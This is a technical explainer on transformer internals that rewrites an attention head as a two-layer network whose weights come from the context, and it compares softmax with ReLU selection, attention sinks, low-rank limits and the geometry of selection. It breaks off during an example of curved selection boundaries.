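# Attention heads as two-layer networks built from the context: selection, readout and what they explain about a model's computation

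## What attention heads and feed-forward layers compute

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models, alternate layers of attention heads with feed-forward layers. An attention head carries information from earlier positions in a text to the position where the model is making a prediction. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately and is an ordinary neural network with two layers. The formula for an attention head can be written in the same two-layer form, with weights that come from the text itself. Its first layer scores and selects earlier positions, and its second layer adds up what they hold. Most introductions instead present the two as different kinds of machinery and describe attention as looking things up in the text.

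Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. A practical question for the field is whether separating selection from readout, as the two-layer form does, helps to explain what a trained model computes or only changes the notation.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It is trained to predict the token that comes after a stretch of text (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*), and it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The open model Muse Glimmer 30B, for example, has a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens and 52 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one feed-forward layer (Meta, 2026, *Muse Glimmer 30B*).

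The model begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Muse Glimmer's embeddings have 6,656 entries. From there on, every position in the text has a vector of that length, and each component computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Write $x$ for the vector at one position and $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. One layer, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, is then

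$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h(X), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

After Muse Glimmer's 52 layers, the vector at a position is the sum of the token's embedding, 1,664 head outputs and 52 feed-forward outputs.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel. Components affect one another only through what they add to the stream, which does no processing itself. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it. Researchers say a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream's vector by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

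To make a prediction, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token. This gives every token a number $z_k$, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Multiplication distributes over addition, so each logit is a sum with one term for every head and every feed-forward layer. Researchers can therefore measure how much a given head contributed directly to a given token's logit.

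Layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size before a component uses it, which keeps training stable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a common current version, which divides by the root mean square of the entries. The scale factor depends on the whole vector, so the separate contributions to a logit add up exactly only if we hold that factor at its value from the run. In the single-component formulas below, $x$ is the vector after rescaling.

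### The feed-forward layer

A feed-forward layer multiplies the vector at one position by a first weight matrix, applies a simple function $g$ to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(xW_1)\,W_2$$

The function $g$ is the activation function. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In that transformer, the stream had 512 entries and the vector between the two matrices had 2,048. In Muse Glimmer, the vector between the two matrices has 19,968.

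Each entry of the middle vector is a hidden unit, and it has one column of $W_1$ and one row of $W_2$ to itself. The column sets what the unit responds to. The row is what the unit adds to the stream. Unit by unit, the layer is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{u} g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\; w^{\text{out}}_u$$

where $w^{\text{in}}_u$ is column $u$ of $W_1$ and $w^{\text{out}}_u$ is row $u$ of $W_2$. The dot product inside $g$ is the unit's score, and it is large when the stream points in the direction of the column. With ReLU, a unit with a score of 3 adds three times its row to the stream, and a unit with a score of −1.5 adds nothing. For any one input, then, some units are off and the rest form a plain linear map, a fact that Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, take as the starting point for their account of attention. The pairing of columns that match with rows that come back out is also why some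 researchers describe feed-forward layers as memories.

The activation function gives a mathematical reason to study single units. Without it, one could rotate the middle vector in any way, undo the rotation inside $W_2$, and get the same output, so no single entry would have any special standing. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so in general a rotation can no longer be undone this way. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that single units are therefore more likely to mean something on their own, though this is not guaranteed.

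Most current models use a more complicated unit. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models with an activation called SwiGLU, and Muse Glimmer has it too. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, spell out the difference. A SwiGLU unit has two input vectors, a gate and a linear input, and its activation is

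$$\text{Swish}(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}}_u)\,(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)$$

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the same unit adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. The plain ReLU layer is a simplification, though the pairing of an input side with a single output row survives.

### The attention head

A feed-forward layer has no access to other positions. A head does, and it uses three vectors to get at them. At the current position $t$, the head computes a query $q_t = x_t W_Q$. At every position $i$ up to and including $t$, it computes a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$. These vectors are short: 128 entries in Muse Glimmer, against 6,656 in the stream. The match between the query and a key gives the score of that position:

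$$s_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in the query vector. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push softmax into a range where training barely changes the weights.

Positions after $t$ take no part. Implementations set their scores to minus infinity, and softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of zero. Without this causal mask the model could, during training, copy the very token it has to predict. Softmax over the remaining scores gives the attention pattern, a set of weights $a_{t,i}$ that sum to one. The head adds up the values with these weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ brings the result back to the width of the stream. In one line:

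$$\text{head}(x_t; X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_t W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) X\, W_V W_O$$

The four weight matrices occur in two products. $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, the QK circuit, determines the scores, and $W_V W_O$, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes when it selects a position. Elhage and colleagues found a simple example in small models. Their tokeniser encoded "Ralph" as a single token after a space, but as "R" and "alph" otherwise. In some heads, the QK circuit made "R" attend to an earlier single-token "Ralph", and the OV circuit then raised the probability of "alph".

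"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" justifies treating the circuits separately with a thought experiment, in which a model is run once to record every attention pattern and then run again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers, and ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so the only nonlinear part of a head is its selection.

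Softmax and ReLU select differently. For three positions with scores 2, 0 and −1, softmax gives weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, while ReLU gives 2, 0 and 0. Softmax gives every visible position some weight, and raising one score lowers the weight of every other position, whereas ReLU is applied to each score separately. Softmax weights also sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant. OpenAI's gpt-oss models relax this constraint by adding a learned term to the denominator, which allows a head to attend to nothing.

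The formula so far does not account for word order. Rotary position encoding, which *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) describes in detail, rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. A score then depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content. The values are not rotated, so distance affects the selection but not the readout.

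Other design choices tie selection and readout together. In Muse Glimmer, each set of keys and values serves 16 heads, which differ only in their queries and output matrices. The larger models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) go further and, to save memory, reuse keys as values in the layers that attend over the whole text. The same vector then helps select a position and supplies what the head reads from it. Selection and readout are still separate steps, but training cannot adjust them independently.

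### A lookup, or a hidden layer

The terms query, key and value come from a picture of attention as a lookup. Vaswani and colleagues define attention as a function that takes a query and a set of key-value pairs and returns a weighted sum of the values. As Lu and Yang describe this view, softmax produces a probability distribution over positions, and the head returns the average value under that distribution. This picture encouraged researchers to read attention patterns as maps of which words matter, though the reliability of that practice is disputed. It also led engineers to design forms of attention that approximate the same distribution with less computation.

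Lu and Yang propose treating the attention scores as a hidden layer, with one hidden unit for each position in the text. The weights then don't have to be probabilities, because softmax is only one possible activation function. This also makes a head comparable to a feed-forward layer, because both compute a score for each unit and add up the vectors of the active units.

An attention head rewritten exactly as a two-layer network gives the same output as the original on every input, so no observation of the model's behaviour could favour one form over the other. Elhage and colleagues argue that rewriting is still worthwhile because the same computation has many equivalent forms, and the one that runs fastest on a computer is probably not the one that people find easiest to reason about. The two-layer form is therefore useful only if it helps people notice or predict something that is hard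 to see when the head is described as a lookup.

### Three tests of an explanation

An account of a model's internals may include a correct formula, units that a person can name, or a prediction of what happens when someone intervenes on the model. These are separate, and an account can include the first without the other two.

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers that have a single layer of attention and no feed-forward layers. They multiplied out the matrices until every entry related one token to another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV matrix of one head had about 2.5 billion entries. They compared the result to a giant linear regression or a large database, since the algorithm was fully known but too large for anyone to hold in their head. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates two grades of correctness, matching the model's outputs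 and matching its intermediate steps as well. The two-layer form of a head always meets both, because its hidden vector is the head's own list of scores, so passing this test counts for little.

Naming what a direction represents is harder. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The direction was active when text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and also for pictures of the bridge. This sensitivity alone would also fit a direction for bridges or landmarks in general, so the researchers checked specificity and found the strongest activations only where the Golden Gate Bridge was present.

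A name for a unit can fit all the available examples and still be wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a neuron in a translation model whose training text contains only male doctors and no other men. "Doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well until someone tests it on a text with a female doctor or a man who isn't a doctor. The choice of unit may also be wrong. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise treating it as a hypothesis, since the organisation that matters may lie in groups of units or in whole circuits. Hidden units are harder to name in heads than in feed-forward layers. A feed-forward unit keeps its weights from one text to the next, so a researcher can collect the passages that activate it. The hidden unit of a head is a position, such as the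 seventeenth token, and it holds something different in every text, so any lasting name has to apply to the QK and OV circuits.

For the third test, a researcher changes something inside the model and compares the result with what the account predicts. When Anthropic's researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge direction to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge. Such an effect shows that a component matters, but Hu and colleagues warn that it may not show what the component does, because the rest of the system also reacts. If a researcher removes an attention head, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance which quantities should change and which should not. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretations have a stable unit, predictable effects and clear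 criteria for failure, and judge that many current ones fall short.

The split between selection and readout implies that changing a key while leaving the value alone should shift the attention weights but not the value vector at each position. Changing only a value should leave the weights the same. The formula guarantees both results within a single head, but the rest of the model may respond unpredictably, because later layers can compensate for the change.

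## Rewriting an attention head as a two-layer network

Regrouping the factors in the formula for an attention head turns it into a two-layer network. The algebra takes a few lines, but it is harder to tell how far the result behaves like an ordinary network, which depends on the activation function and on where the weights come from.

### The derivation

Write $\sigma$ for the function that turns scores into weights, so that it can stand for softmax or for something else. The output of one head at position $t$ is then

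$$\text{head}(x_t; X) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{x_t W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) X\, W_V W_O$$

The matrix $X$ has $t$ rows and leaves out later positions, so the formula needs no causal mask. Matrix multiplication is associative, which means that we may group the factors as we like. Software computes the query $x_t W_Q$ and the keys $X W_K$ first, because these are short vectors. Multiplying out everything except $x_t$ instead leaves one matrix inside the activation function and one outside it:

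$$W^{(1)}(X) = \frac{W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad W^{(2)}(X) = X\, W_V W_O$$

The head becomes

$$\text{head}(x_t; X) = \sigma\big(x_t\, W^{(1)}(X)\big)\, W^{(2)}(X)$$

which has the form of the feed-forward layer, $g(xW_1)W_2$. The first matrix has $t$ columns and the second has $t$ rows, so the vector between them has $t$ entries, one hidden unit for each position. Unit $i$ has the input vector $W_Q W_K^{\top} x_i^{\top}/\sqrt{d_h}$ and the output vector $x_i W_V W_O$. Training sets the four matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ once, but $X$ changes with the text, and the same head therefore gives a different two-layer network for every text.

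In any layer after the first, $X$ is only loosely "the text". The row $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, and earlier heads may have added information from other positions to it. For example, the hidden unit for a person's surname may also carry the first name.

Lu and Yang published this derivation in February 2026 as the basis for HyperMLP, a modified attention layer. McCormick (2025) had merged the same matrices a year earlier in *Patterns and Messages*, a series of blog posts. McCormick calls a unit's input vector a pattern and its output vector a message. The merged form would be slow to run. If the stream has 4,096 entries and each head has 128, multiplying a vector by the merged value-output matrix takes about 16 million multiplications, while using the two narrow matrices separately takes about 1 million.

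He, Han and Huang (2026) apply the same reading to image models in *Linear-Time Global Visual Modeling without Explicit Attention*. They treat the query as the network's input, the keys as the first-layer weights and the values as the second-layer weights. They argue from this that a model can combine information from a whole image without explicit attention weights. The identity alone does not support that, because the hidden layer's activations are the attention weights. A network of a different design could do without them, but it would have to be trained to find out whether it works as well.

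### The QK and OV circuits as two layers

The first-layer matrix is the QK circuit multiplied by the context, and the second-layer matrix is the context multiplied by the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns instead of rows, so they write the QK circuit as $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and the OV circuit as $W_O W_V$. They also use both names for the much larger token-to-token matrices of their one-layer models.

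An attention head's choice of position is separable from what it moves. Once the current token has given a position a certain weight, the effect on the output depends only on that position. In the two-layer form, this means that each hidden unit has a single output row, which the input can scale but cannot change in direction.

This restriction can cause errors. Suppose that a head in a one-layer model helps to predict "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" by attending to "keep" from either "in" or "at". The unit for "keep" has only one row, which has to raise both "mind" and "bay", so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights of their one-layer models. These errors follow from the separation of selection and readout, though other components could mask them in a larger model.

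The merged form also shows that a single entry of a query or key has no meaning of its own in a head without rotary position encoding. For any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ by $W_Q M$ and $W_K$ by $W_K (M^{-1})^{\top}$ changes the queries and keys but leaves $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, and therefore the head's output, unchanged. Lu and Yang accordingly treat the four learned matrices as factors of two larger ones and give no special status to queries, keys and values.

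Variants of attention differ in which layer they change. Rotary position encoding inserts a rotation $R_{t-i}$ into the first layer, so the score before scaling becomes $x_t W_Q R_{t-i} W_K^{\top} x_i^{\top}$. The QK circuit is then a different matrix for each distance, and a unit's input vector changes as the current token gets further from the unit's position. Output gating changes the second layer to $X W_V G(x_t) W_O$, where the gate $G(x_t)$ depends on the current token and scales the entries of each value. This weakens the separation that Elhage and colleagues describe, because the direction a head writes from a position now depends on the token that attends to it.

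A layer contains many heads. The original transformer joined the heads' results end to end and multiplied the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one for each head. If $r_h$ is the weighted sum of values in head $h$, then

$$[\,r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_H\,] \begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} \\ \vdots \\ W_O^{H} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h W_O^{h} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sigma\big(x_t W^{(1)}_h(X)\big)\, W^{(2)}_h(X)$$

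An attention layer is therefore a sum of $H$ two-layer networks applied to the same input. Softmax normalises the scores within each head separately, so raising one position's score lowers the weights of the other positions in that head and leaves the weights in other heads unchanged.

### A worked example

Take a stream with two entries and a context of three positions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, where the last is the current one. Let the QK circuit be the identity matrix, so that a score is simply a dot product, and let the OV circuit swap the two coordinates. There is no scaling. Then

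$$W^{(1)}(X) = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)}(X) = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying $(1,-1)$ by the first matrix gives the scores $1$, $-1$ and $2$.

| Position | Vector | Score | Row it writes | ReLU activation | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.04 |
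| 3 (current) | (1, −1) | 2 | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0.71 |

With ReLU, the second position contributes nothing and the head writes $1\cdot(0,1) + 2\cdot(-1,1) = (-2, 3)$. With softmax, all three positions contribute and the head writes about $(-0.67, 0.96)$.

The ReLU version selects a sub-network in the strict sense. Lu and Yang write ReLU as multiplication by a diagonal matrix $D$ with a one for every positive score and a zero for every other. Here $D$ has the diagonal $1, 0, 1$, and the whole head reduces to a single matrix:

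$$W^{(1)} D\, W^{(2)} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad (1,-1)\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} = (-2, 3)$$

Softmax allows no such reduction, since it never sets a weight to zero and its weights vary smoothly with the input.

Adding 2 to every score makes them 3, 1 and 4. The softmax weights don't change, because the factor $e^2$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. But the ReLU head now selects all three positions, and its output changes to $(-3, 7)$. A bias term that adds the same vector to every key shifts the scores in this way, so it moves the selection threshold in a ReLU head but has no effect in a softmax head.

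Doubling the scores, by contrast, doubles the ReLU output and leaves the selected positions unchanged. With softmax, the weights shift to about 0.12, 0.00 and 0.88, so the direction of the output changes too. ReLU therefore depends on where zero lies, while softmax depends on the differences between scores.

### How softmax and ReLU select

A softmax unit has no activation of its own. If $a_i$ is the weight of position $i$ and $s_j$ the score of position $j$, then

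$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i(\delta_{ij} - a_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Raising the first score in the example from 1 to 2 cuts the weight of the third position from 0.71 to 0.49, although the third position's own match has not changed. McCormick describes this as a competition between tokens. It complicates any explanation of why a head attended to some position, because a good match is not enough and the other matches have to be worse.

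The requirement that weights sum to one also limits a softmax head's output to weighted averages of the rows of $W^{(2)}(X)$. In the example, these rows are the corners of a triangle that does not contain $(0,0)$, so no choice of scores makes the softmax head output the zero vector. A ReLU head outputs the zero vector whenever every score is zero or negative.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves a theorem based on this difference. An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that receives most of a head's attention whatever the text contains. In Ran-Milo's task, each sequence starts with a marker token that has no content, and one later token is a trigger. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far, except the marker, at the trigger and zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo chose this task because some heads in trained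 models seem to work this way, such as one in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text.

For a single softmax layer, Ran-Milo proves that as the worst-case error goes to zero, the weight on the marker goes to one at every position except the trigger, with probability as close to one as desired. If substantial weight fell on ordinary tokens at a position where the output must be zero, the OV circuit would have to map those tokens to almost nothing. It can't do that, because it must also output their content at the trigger. The proof uses only two properties of softmax, that the total weight stays above some positive constant and that adding a key never raises the weight of an existing one.

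A ReLU head can solve the task perfectly without a sink. Suppose the query has an entry that is 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere, every key except the marker's has a matching entry of 1, and the OV circuit is the identity. At the trigger, the marker's score is 0 and all the others are 1, so dividing by the number of ordinary positions gives the average. Elsewhere every score is 0. The sink in this task therefore comes from normalising the weights, and a head that attends mostly to the first token in an attention map may be inactive. The learned term that OpenAI's gpt-oss models add to the softmax denominator is another way to avoid the sink. In the two-layer form, this term is an extra hidden unit with a learned score and an output row of zeros.

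ReLU attention needs scaling because duplicating every position in the context doubles the output of an unscaled ReLU head, while a softmax head's output stays the same. The standard form, according to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), divides by the sequence length. Lu and Yang instead divide the score vector by its Euclidean norm. For the scores 1, −1 and 2, the norm is $\sqrt{6}$, so the output shrinks to about $(-0.82, 1.22)$, but the same two positions remain selected.

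Exact zeros can also save computation, because skipping a position with zero weight causes no error. *HSR-Enhanced Sparse Attention Acceleration* (2024) shows that when a ReLU head subtracts a suitable threshold from its scores, at most $2n^{4/5}$ of $n$ positions have nonzero weight with high probability, under the paper's assumptions about how the scores are distributed. For 100,000 positions, that is at most 20,000.

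Never reaching zero does not make softmax a blunt selector, however. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, calculate how much the unwanted positions interfere when a query exactly equals one of the keys and all keys and values are random. They leave out the softmax denominator, which scales signal and noise alike. With $N$ positions and keys of $d_h$ entries, the ratio of noise to signal is approximately

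$$\text{ReLU: } \frac{N}{2d_h}, \qquad \text{exponential: } \frac{N}{\exp\!\big(2(\sqrt{d_h} - 1)\big)}$$

For 8,192 positions and random keys of 128 entries, the noise is 32 times the signal with ReLU and about a hundred-thousandth of it with the exponential. About half of the random keys have a positive score and so pass through ReLU, whereas the exponential makes the best match far larger than the rest. Trained keys are not random, and if training gives the irrelevant positions negative scores, ReLU sets them to zero and the calculation no longer applies.

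### Three stages of memory

For heads with a ReLU-type activation, Lu and Yang describe the computation as a narrowing in three stages. They begin with a global memory space, the set of all pairs $(u, v)$ of vectors in the stream. The trained parameters assign to every such pair a score and an output:

$$\alpha(x_t; u) = x_t W_Q W_K^{\top} u^{\top}, \qquad \beta(v) = v\, W_V W_O$$

The text then picks out a finite context pool. In an ordinary head the pool consists of the pairs $(x_1, x_1), \ldots, (x_t, x_t)$, since the same stream vector supplies both the key and the value. The current token narrows the pool to the activated memory, which contains the pairs with a positive score. The output is the sum over those pairs,

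$$\text{head}(x_t; X) = \frac{1}{\rho} \sum_{i\,:\,\alpha(x_t; x_i) > 0} \alpha(x_t; x_i)\, \beta(x_i)$$

where $\rho$ is the positive number that normalises the scores. In the worked example, the pool has three pairs and the activated memory has the first and the third.

The global space is a memory only in a loose sense. It contains every possible pair, but the parameters store a rule for scoring and writing any pair that occurs rather than storing particular pairs. The context pool is closer to a memory in the usual sense. Zhong and colleagues describe attention as a short-term memory that the model discards after processing a text, and the feed-forward layers as a long-term memory from training.

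The last stage also depends on the activation function. Softmax gives every pair in the pool a positive weight, so the activated memory is always the whole pool. Linear attention, which has no activation function, also activates the whole pool, but some pairs have negative weights. For the softmax models in general use, the three-stage account is informative only with a cut-off below which a weight counts as zero, and the formula does not include one.

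### A network that grows with the text

McCormick describes the same computation token by token. When a new token arrives, the head uses it to add one input vector and one output vector to the network, then runs the enlarged network on that same token. After five thousand tokens, the head therefore has five thousand hidden units. He and colleagues point out that this explains why the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, since a text of $n$ tokens needs $n$ evaluations of a network whose width grows to $n$.

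One can also go from attention to a feed-forward layer. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) replaces the keys and values with trained matrices that are the same for every text, drops the query projection and the scaling, and allows any activation function. The result is an ordinary two-layer network. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares the formulas for a feed-forward layer and a key-value memory, which differ only in that the memory normalises its weights with softmax.

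McCormick compares the sizes of the two kinds of network in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives it 32 layers, each with 32 heads and a feed-forward layer of 14,336 hidden units. The feed-forward layers have

$$32 \times 14{,}336 = 458{,}752$$

hidden units in total. Each token adds one unit to each of $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ heads. The two totals are equal at $458{,}752 / 1{,}024 = 448$ tokens. McCormick's figure is 494, because of an arithmetic slip in the number of feed-forward units. At 8,192 tokens, the heads have about 8.4 million units, 18 times as many as the feed-forward layers.

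Counting units overstates the size of the heads. A feed-forward unit in Llama 3 8B has a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector, each with 4,096 trained numbers. The text-dependent part of a head's unit is a key and a value with 128 numbers each, and four heads share each key and value. A token therefore adds only $32 \times 8 \times 256 = 65{,}536$ new numbers, compared with 5.6 billion in the feed-forward layers. The heads would match the feed-forward layers at 86,016 tokens by this measure, instead of at 448 tokens when counting units.

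### Where the resemblance ends

In an ordinary network, the weights do not depend on the input. A head breaks this rule for one of its units, because the current token is itself a row of $X$. Leaving out the scaling and writing $A = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and $B = W_V W_O$, a head with plain ReLU is

$$\text{head}(x_t; X) = \sum_{i<t} \text{ReLU}(x_t A x_i^{\top})\, x_i B \;+\; \text{ReLU}(x_t A x_t^{\top})\, x_t B$$

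The units for earlier positions behave like ordinary ReLU units, with scores that are linear in $x_t$. The current token's score with itself is quadratic in $x_t$, and its contribution to the output is cubic. In the worked example, doubling the current vector to $(2,-2)$ changes the output to $(-16, 18)$, because the third score goes from 2 to 8 and its row goes from $(-1,1)$ to $(-2,2)$. With the old weights, the output would only double, to $(-4, 6)$. Normalisation prevents such a doubling of the vector in a trained model, but changing the vector's direction also changes the weights. Lu and Yang note that $x_t$ and $X$ are not independent, which matters for results that hold the context fixed while the current token varies, including their theorems about selection regions.

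Another difference is that a head cannot learn its hidden units. A feed-forward layer can learn what each unit responds to, and one unit could in principle learn to detect a combination of several properties. In a head, hidden unit $i$ always belongs to position $i$, and no trained matrix mixes the units before or after the activation function. Without position encoding, shuffling the earlier tokens would reorder the hidden units but leave the head's output unchanged. Lu and Yang regard the fixed tie between units and positions as a limitation of standard attention, and HyperMLP adds trained mixing across positions so that one hidden unit can draw on several tokens.

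The two matrices also have a much lower rank than their size allows. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) defines both circuits of a head as products of low-rank projections. In Llama 3 8B, each circuit is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with a rank of at most 128. McCormick warns that the merged form hides this low rank.

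The 128 entries of the query determine all 8,192 selection scores of a head with 8,192 positions, so the head cannot select an arbitrary set of positions. In the readout, all 8,192 output rows lie in the same space of at most 128 dimensions, while the 14,336 output rows of a feed-forward layer can span all 4,096 dimensions. Lu and Yang prove that tightening this limit affects selection and readout differently. The worked example has the same kind of constraint, with three hidden units and a two-dimensional stream. Its third context vector is the first minus the second, so for any input to these fixed weights, the third score is the first score minus the second, and the third output row is the first row minus the second.

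## What can be proved from the two-layer form

Some proofs about ordinary two-layer networks take only a few lines and also apply to an attention head written in that form. Their assumptions need more care, because a head's weights come from the text, including the current token.

### Low rank in selection and readout

Neither layer of a head in Llama 3 8B can have a rank above 128, although the stream has 4,096 entries. The theorem by Lu and Yang on the effects of such a limit covers any block of the form

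$$f(x) = x + \sigma(xW^{(1)})\,W^{(2)}$$

where the first term is the residual stream and $\sigma$ may be any function of the scores, including softmax.

If $W^{(2)}$ has rank $r$, its rows span an $r$-dimensional space. The update $f(x) - x$ is a vector multiplied by $W^{(2)}$, so it is a weighted sum of these rows and lies in that space for every input $x$.

Now suppose that $W^{(1)}$ has rank $r$ instead. It then factors as $W^{(1)} = LR$, where $L$ has $r$ columns, and

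$$f(x) = x + \sigma\big((xL)R\big)\,W^{(2)}$$

The update depends on the input only through the $r$ numbers in $xL$. The theorem does not confine the update to $r$ dimensions.

In a head, the second matrix is $XW_VW_O$. It changes with the text, but its rows are always combinations of the rows of $W_O$. In Llama 3 8B, $W_O$ has 128 rows per head and the model has 4,096 dimensions, so a head cannot write in the remaining 3,968 dimensions, whatever the text. The 32 heads in a layer can together write in all of them, because $32 \times 128 = 4{,}096$.

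For selection, $L$ is $W_Q$. With a fixed context, any two current tokens with the same query receive the same update. In a real head, the current token also supplies a key and a value, so a change to the token is guaranteed to preserve the update only if it leaves the query, key and value all unchanged. The token can still vary in at least $4{,}096 - 3 \times 128 = 3{,}712$ dimensions without changing the head's output at that position.

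The theorem implies that fine-tuning can make a head write outside its existing 128 dimensions only by changing $W_O$. Training only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ changes how the head weights positions, but not which directions it can write in. Training $W_V$ doesn't add directions either, because $W_O$ is applied after it.

Lu and Yang also use the theorem to argue that a designer with a fixed number of parameters should shrink the selection layer before the readout. The proof does not establish this, because it does not compare how much accuracy is lost by shrinking each layer. A head that must find one token among thousands, and copy only whether it is singular or plural, may need more parameters for selection than for readout. Lu and Yang acknowledge that the effect can depend on the task. In their training runs, softmax heads did better with a smaller selection layer and ReLU heads with a smaller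 readout, a difference the theorem cannot explain because it holds for every activation function.

Softmax may lose less than ReLU when the selection layer shrinks, and the case $r = 1$ suggests a possible reason. Every score is then a fixed number times a single quantity $p$ that depends on the input. A ReLU head can therefore write in only two directions, one for positive $p$ and one for negative $p$. In a softmax head, the relative weights of the positions keep changing as $p$ grows, so the output can follow a curve through many dimensions.

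### The geometry of selection

With a fixed context, a ReLU head selects position $i$ when $x \cdot b_i > 0$, where $b_i$ is column $i$ of $W^{(1)}(X)$. The inputs where $x \cdot b_i = 0$ form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The hyperplanes for all the positions divide the input space into regions. Within a region, the head selects the same positions for every input, so it acts as a single matrix.

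In the worked example above, the columns were $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The boundaries are three lines through the origin, which divide the plane into six regions. Three positions have eight subsets, so two never occur. Since the third score is the first minus the second, no input selects the first position alone, and none selects the second and third without the first.

Dividing the scores by their Euclidean norm does not move the boundaries between regions, but the head is then generally no longer linear within a region. If every score is at least $\delta$ from zero, changing each by less than $\delta$ does not change the selected set.

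A softmax head has no such boundaries, but hyperplanes still determine which position gets the most weight. Position $i$ gets more weight than position $j$ when $x \cdot (b_i - b_j) > 0$, which holds on one side of a hyperplane. For a fixed context, the regions in which a given position gets the most weight therefore have flat sides. Rotary position encoding doesn't change this, because its rotations depend on distance and not on the content of the current token.

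The fixed context matters here. In the worked example, the third position is the current token. If its key changes with the input, its score is $x \cdot x$, positive for every nonzero input. The head then always selects the third position, and only two boundary lines and four regions remain. With other QK circuits, the boundary for the current token's own score is generally curved.

Lu and Yang prove that boundaries generally curve when the weights that mix positions depend on the input, as they do in HyperMLP. One of their examples has two positions with the scores

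$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_2 + \phi(x_1)\,x_1, \qquad \phi(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

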